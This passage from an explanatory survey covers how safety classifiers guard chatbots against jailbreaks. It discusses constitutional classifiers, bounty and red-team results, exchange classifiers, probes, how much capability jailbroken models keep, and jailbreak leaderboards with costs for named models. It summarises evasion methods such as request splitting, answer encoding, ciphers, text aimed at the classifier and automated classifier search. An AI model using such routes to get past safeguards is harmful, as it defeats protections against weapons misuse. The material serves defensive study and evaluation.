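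Adding examples doesn't always help a detector find more malware. *VOLTRON* (2025) describes a detector that caught nearly all the malware in its test without any examples of the families involved. Giving it a few malware samples reduced its false positives but didn't raise its detection rate. The paper also notes that a few samples may not represent a family if they are too similar. A defender would learn little more from thirty copies of the same program with different file names than from one copy.

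The same problem would arise with a phishing campaign, because the first messages a provider catches may all come from one template. The provider could use a language model to rewrite them into variants, as Peng and colleagues did with jailbreaks. Using several models would be better, because the research on rewritten phishing found that detectors respond differently to messages from different models. Sangfor used several models for its guard, partly for variety.

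### People and new kinds of phishing

Employers also try to teach employees to recognise phishing from examples. Like a filter, an employee may learn to spot only messages similar to the examples, so someone who has studied fake invoices may not become more suspicious of a fake password reset.

Jain, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human and Machine Confidence in Phishing Email Detection*, compared people with simple classifiers trained on real emails. Both judged 20 emails written by ChatGPT, half of them phishing. People were right about 71 per cent of the time on average, and their majority verdicts were about as accurate as the best classifier. With only 20 emails, each mistake changes the score by 5 percentage points, so a small difference between people and machines would not have shown up.

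The participants used a wider range of clues than the classifiers. They pointed to words about payments, links and deadlines, while the classifiers relied more on words such as "account" and "bank". Clues about what the sender wants the reader to do seem more likely to remain useful against a new kind of phishing than the name of a business. But Jain and colleagues didn't train the participants, so their results can't show whether training on one kind of phishing helps people recognise another.

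They also cite a large study in Thailand's financial sector, in which differences in phishing awareness between age groups shrank after training. Greater awareness could come from remembering the course's examples or from learning to recognise new kinds of phishing. To find out which, an employer could train one group on fake invoices, leave another untrained, and send both groups fake password resets. The test would need genuine password resets too, because a course that made people suspicious of every email would otherwise appear to help them recognise new kinds of phishing.

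## Classifiers trained from written rules about harm

Anthropic and Sangfor needed examples of an attack before they could update a guard to stop it. A developer can also start from a description of what the guard should block. For instance, a mail provider could have a language model write thousands of mortgage advertisements in as many styles and languages as possible, along with thousands of harmless letters about mortgages in the same styles. Because the advertisements and letters would have similar wording, a filter trained on them would have to learn to tell them apart by what they offer.

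In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for chatbots from a written "constitution" that lists the kinds of content a chatbot may and may not provide. On chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes common medicines, the properties of household chemicals and school chemistry.

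These rules describe what the attacker wants to obtain. Someone who wants to know how to purify a restricted chemical can ask in French, in cipher or as part of a story, but an answer that leaves out the purification is useless to them. The attacker needs this content just as a malicious PDF needs its conserved features, but developers can write the content down without running experiments to find it. The classifier must still learn from examples to recognise the content when it is disguised.

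### From rules to training data

A language model without safety training writes requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers translate and paraphrase these texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. Another model uses descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to generate new attacks of the same kinds. The developers then add a large collection of harmless messages and fine-tune language models on the whole set.

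If the training data contains a forbidden request in twenty languages and formats, and a school chemistry question in the same twenty, language and format don't predict the label. Relying on them therefore doesn't make the classifier more accurate in training. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved as they added more kinds of rewriting. But the training data covers only the kinds of rewriting that the developers or their programs produce, much as adversarial training covers only the changes in Δ.

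The system has two classifiers. One reads the user's message and also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot. The other reads the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate is too high. If sₜ is the estimate after token t, training compares the correct label with

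pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max over τ ≤ t of s_τ,

where ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. At first every token's estimate counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end only the highest estimate so far counts. This matches how the system works in use, because one high estimate ends the answer and later low ones can't bring it back.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributes by replaying a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. These prompts got harmful answers about 16 per cent of the time from a model with no safety training and 14 per cent from one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the figure to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The 16 per cent is surprisingly low for an unprotected model, and Sharma and colleagues think this is because the testers had changed their questions so much to get past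 the classifiers that many no longer asked for anything harmful.

### What testers found in 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the great majority of questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours of work they submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

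Nine reports did contain answers to more than six questions at that standard. Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The grading program checked each answer for expected points, so a long, rambling answer could score well. Other testers reworded a question until it seemed innocent and got a less harmful answer. They got past the classifier, but at a high cost of change, W, in the attacker's formula, because they gave up part of what they wanted to know. One apparent success relied on a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

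The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a public service. A later version, with a longer list of permitted content and smaller classifiers, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though by more on questions about chemistry, and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. Sharma and colleagues tested it on attacks that used techniques they had kept out of its training. These attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and under 5 per cent of the time with them. Few tests of guards check so directly whether they work against new techniques. However, the attacks were a fixed collection aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, and the developers had used their jailbreak collection to choose the classifiers' thresholds.

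People who could adapt did better. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. According to Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent around 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that showed whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have updated them once it noticed an attack.

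### Reading the answer together with the question

Testers found two general ways around the first system. They split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless separately, or they had the model phrase its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the question. The second method works because the output classifier checks the answer without the question.

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to stop chatbots from helping with just one task, making bombs. Safety training, adversarial training and several existing classifiers each failed against at least one kind of attack. One of the classifiers, built on a stronger language model than the others, withstood most attacks but failed completely against text that gave instructions to the classifier itself. Wang and colleagues then built a classifier that read the question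 together with the answer and worked through a checklist before deciding. It did best overall and missed only one of 321 known jailbreaks, but that jailbreak worked consistently, so an attacker who knew it could reuse it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of an answer in light of the question. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the 2 in the new design worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

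The rate of serious vulnerabilities therefore fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If the two designs were equally secure and every attempt had the same chance of success, the new one would do this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. The smaller classifier can produce many false positives because its alarms lead only to a second check, not to a refusal. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in this two-stage system, but none of them produced answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty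 programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe. While the chatbot reads and writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers for every token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up, which costs almost nothing. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for one openly available model, a probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high, the system calls the larger classifier and combines the two scores:

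final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier.

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe may also be harder to evade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker can manipulate the model's final output more easily than its internal representation of the request.

The table compares the four systems. Refusals are a percentage of real traffic, and computing cost is relative to the old design.

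| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refused (%) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The final system flagged one request in 2,000 during a month of trials on real traffic, and some of those may have been genuine attacks. Over 1,700 hours of testing produced no method that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The progress in cost is clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker, because even the old design would have about a 15 per cent chance of showing at most one vulnerability in that many attempts.

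### What a disguise costs the attacker

The methods that got past the first system also made the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues used two of them to disguise harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2 per cent right when asked normally, 49 per cent with one method and 32.3 per cent with the other.

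This loss is part of W. A spammer who writes "m0rtgage" loses some customers, and someone who makes a chatbot work with disguised text loses some correct answers. Sharma and colleagues model a dangerous project as a series of steps that all have to succeed, so small losses multiply. Suppose there are ten steps, and the model's score on the science test is its chance of getting each one right. It would get all ten right about 5 per cent of the time when asked normally, but only 0.08 per cent of the time under the milder disguise. An attacker who can't tell a good answer from a bad one would gain very little from this jailbreak. An expert would lose less to the disguise, because they could discard the bad answers and ask again.

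Cunningham and colleagues warned that other disguises might reduce a model's performance less, and later work confirmed this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five tests of science and biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent with no limit on its thinking time.

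The stronger models lose less performance partly because they are better at decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could read some that Haiku 4.5 could not. A given disguise therefore reduces performance less with each new model, even if the attacker does nothing to improve it. In the ten-step example, a model that normally gets 90 per cent of steps right would complete the project 35 per cent of the time. A 7.7 per cent loss of accuracy at each step would reduce this to about 16 per cent, a much smaller obstacle than Opus 4 faced.

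Models lose more performance on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 12.0 per cent on a test that mostly measures knowledge of biology. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself, the loss was 40 per cent. The loss may therefore remain large for the most ambitious kinds of misuse, at least until models improve at those too.

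A defender would like disguises that work better to reduce the model's accuracy more. This was roughly true of the ciphers. Some complex ones got 52 to 92 per cent of harmful requests past Anthropic's classifier, and they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks got almost nothing through, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search aimed at the classifier, got 92 to 100 per cent of requests past and reduced the three protected models' accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Searching for longer to get an even lower score from the classifier did not reduce accuracy further. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the attack acts on the classifier and leaves the question intact, so the model can answer as usual.

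This result comes from only 25 harmful requests, but it greatly weakens the case for relying on disguise to make a model's answers worse. It also shows that the bounty programmes provide little evidence about automated attackers. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic recommend that companies arguing for a model's safety shouldn't assume that jailbreaks will make it much less capable.

### What it costs to find a disguise

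Even if an attacker can disguise a request without losing accuracy, finding the disguise takes effort, and that effort has grown for the best-protected models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

However, attackers can choose among models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted 67 known jailbreak techniques, combined them into new attacks, and tested four models with them in July 2026. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500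 put together by experts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

An attacker can easily afford $58 for a method that can be reused on many questions. For the other two models, none of the 1,000 random attempts succeeded, so fewer than about 3 combinations in 1,000 are likely to work. The tests covered whole systems, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to classifiers.

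Most of these attacks are unseen variants of published ones. Timm and colleagues changed the prompts because they expected companies to have blocked the originals, and they found that the underlying methods often still worked against the two weaker models. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Fable 5's clean result also doesn't contradict the jailbreak that led to its suspension, because that method may not have been among the combinations tested.

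Protection in one subject may not extend to others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks on biology for Grok 4.3 and none for the later Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Written rules have the same limitation, because a constitution about chemical weapons gives a classifier no examples of forbidden requests about hacking.

### Guards that read a policy

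Many guards learn from collections of prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and some may score well because the test prompts were in their training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards on prompts from published collections and on 145 newly written ones. The guard with the best overall score got 91.0 per cent of the published prompts right but 33.8 per cent of the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points.

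The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of novelty. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, whereas the published ones included hundreds of harmless messages. Many of the new prompts were also disguised as business or research requests, which makes them harder to classify as well as newer. A small drop doesn't prove that a guard is good, since the guard with the smallest drop was one of two that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

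A classifier might handle new attacks better if it were given a written policy with each conversation and applied the rules directly. Companies could then change the rules without retraining the classifier. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a classifier of this kind and reported leading results on rules that were not in the training data.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether such guards use the policy. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard's larger version gave the new correct verdict in only 36 per cent of cases. It still blocked the rest, presumably because they resembled content it had learned to block. A general language model half its size, which reasoned before answering, was right in 82 per cent of cases, although the two had been about equally good at finding violations under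 the full policy. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent.

Even the strongest models make many mistakes when they apply complicated policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of about 16 to 33 rules and asked which rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set of rules in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3 per cent when the rules included exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9 per cent when the policy also used invented concepts. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard built to read policies, scored 38.6, 2.0 and 0.2 per cent respectively.

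The test is strict because a typical conversation broke five to seven rules and missing one counted as failure, whereas a guard that only has to block the conversation needs to notice just one violation. But even with the rules written out, a common mistake on the simplest ones was to match keywords and ignore who had said what. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own opinion. The conversations also tested guards on new rules but not on new disguises, so a guard could do well on them and still miss an unfamiliar jailbreak.

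### Guards that reason about intent

Another approach is to have the guard identify the user's intent before it decides whether the request is safe. *DT-Guard* (2026) argues that a guard trained only to output a label misses hidden intentions because it has to compress a complicated judgement into one step. The paper instead trains a guard to identify the intent, then the type of harm, then the level of safety. The guard that Li and colleagues built also starts with intent, then looks for the relevant rules. It does most of this reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which makes it about 11 times as fast as a comparable model that writes out its reasoning.

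*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compares guards built from the same model and data, and finds that those trained to reason do better, especially on harder tests. Because everything else was equal, this is good evidence that reasoning caused the improvement, but harder tests don't necessarily include new attacks.

*IntentionReasoner* (2025) tests a guard that reasons about intent against five published jailbreak methods. The guard's largest version let through none of the attacks on one chatbot and 0.8 per cent of those on another, while five other guards let through between 4.8 and 40.8 per cent. Reasoning about intent can't fully explain this result, because the middle-sized version let through 5.2 and 6.8 per cent, more than the smallest version and slightly more than WildGuard, a guard that doesn't reason. GuardReasoner, another guard that reasons, also did worse than WildGuard. Almost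 all the attacks that got past these better guards used the same method, so the ranking depends heavily on how each guard handled it.

To show that reasoning about intent helps against new attack families, researchers would have to exclude a whole family from training and then let attackers adapt to the trained classifier. Good results on published attacks are a poor substitute for this test. Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks defeated many published defences that had done well against existing attacks.
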